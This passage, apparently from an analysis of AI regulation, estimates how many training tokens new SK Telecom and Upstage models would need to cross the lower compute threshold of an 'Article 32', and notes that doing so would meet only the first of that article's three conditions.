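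SK Telecom and Upstage are further from the thresholds. A new SK Telecom model trained from scratch with 33 billion active parameters, as in A.X K2, would need about 51 trillion training tokens to reach the lower threshold. An Upstage model with 15 billion, as in Solar Open 2, would need about 111 trillion. Both companies would probably have to train larger models to cross it, and doing so would meet only the first of Article 32's three conditions.
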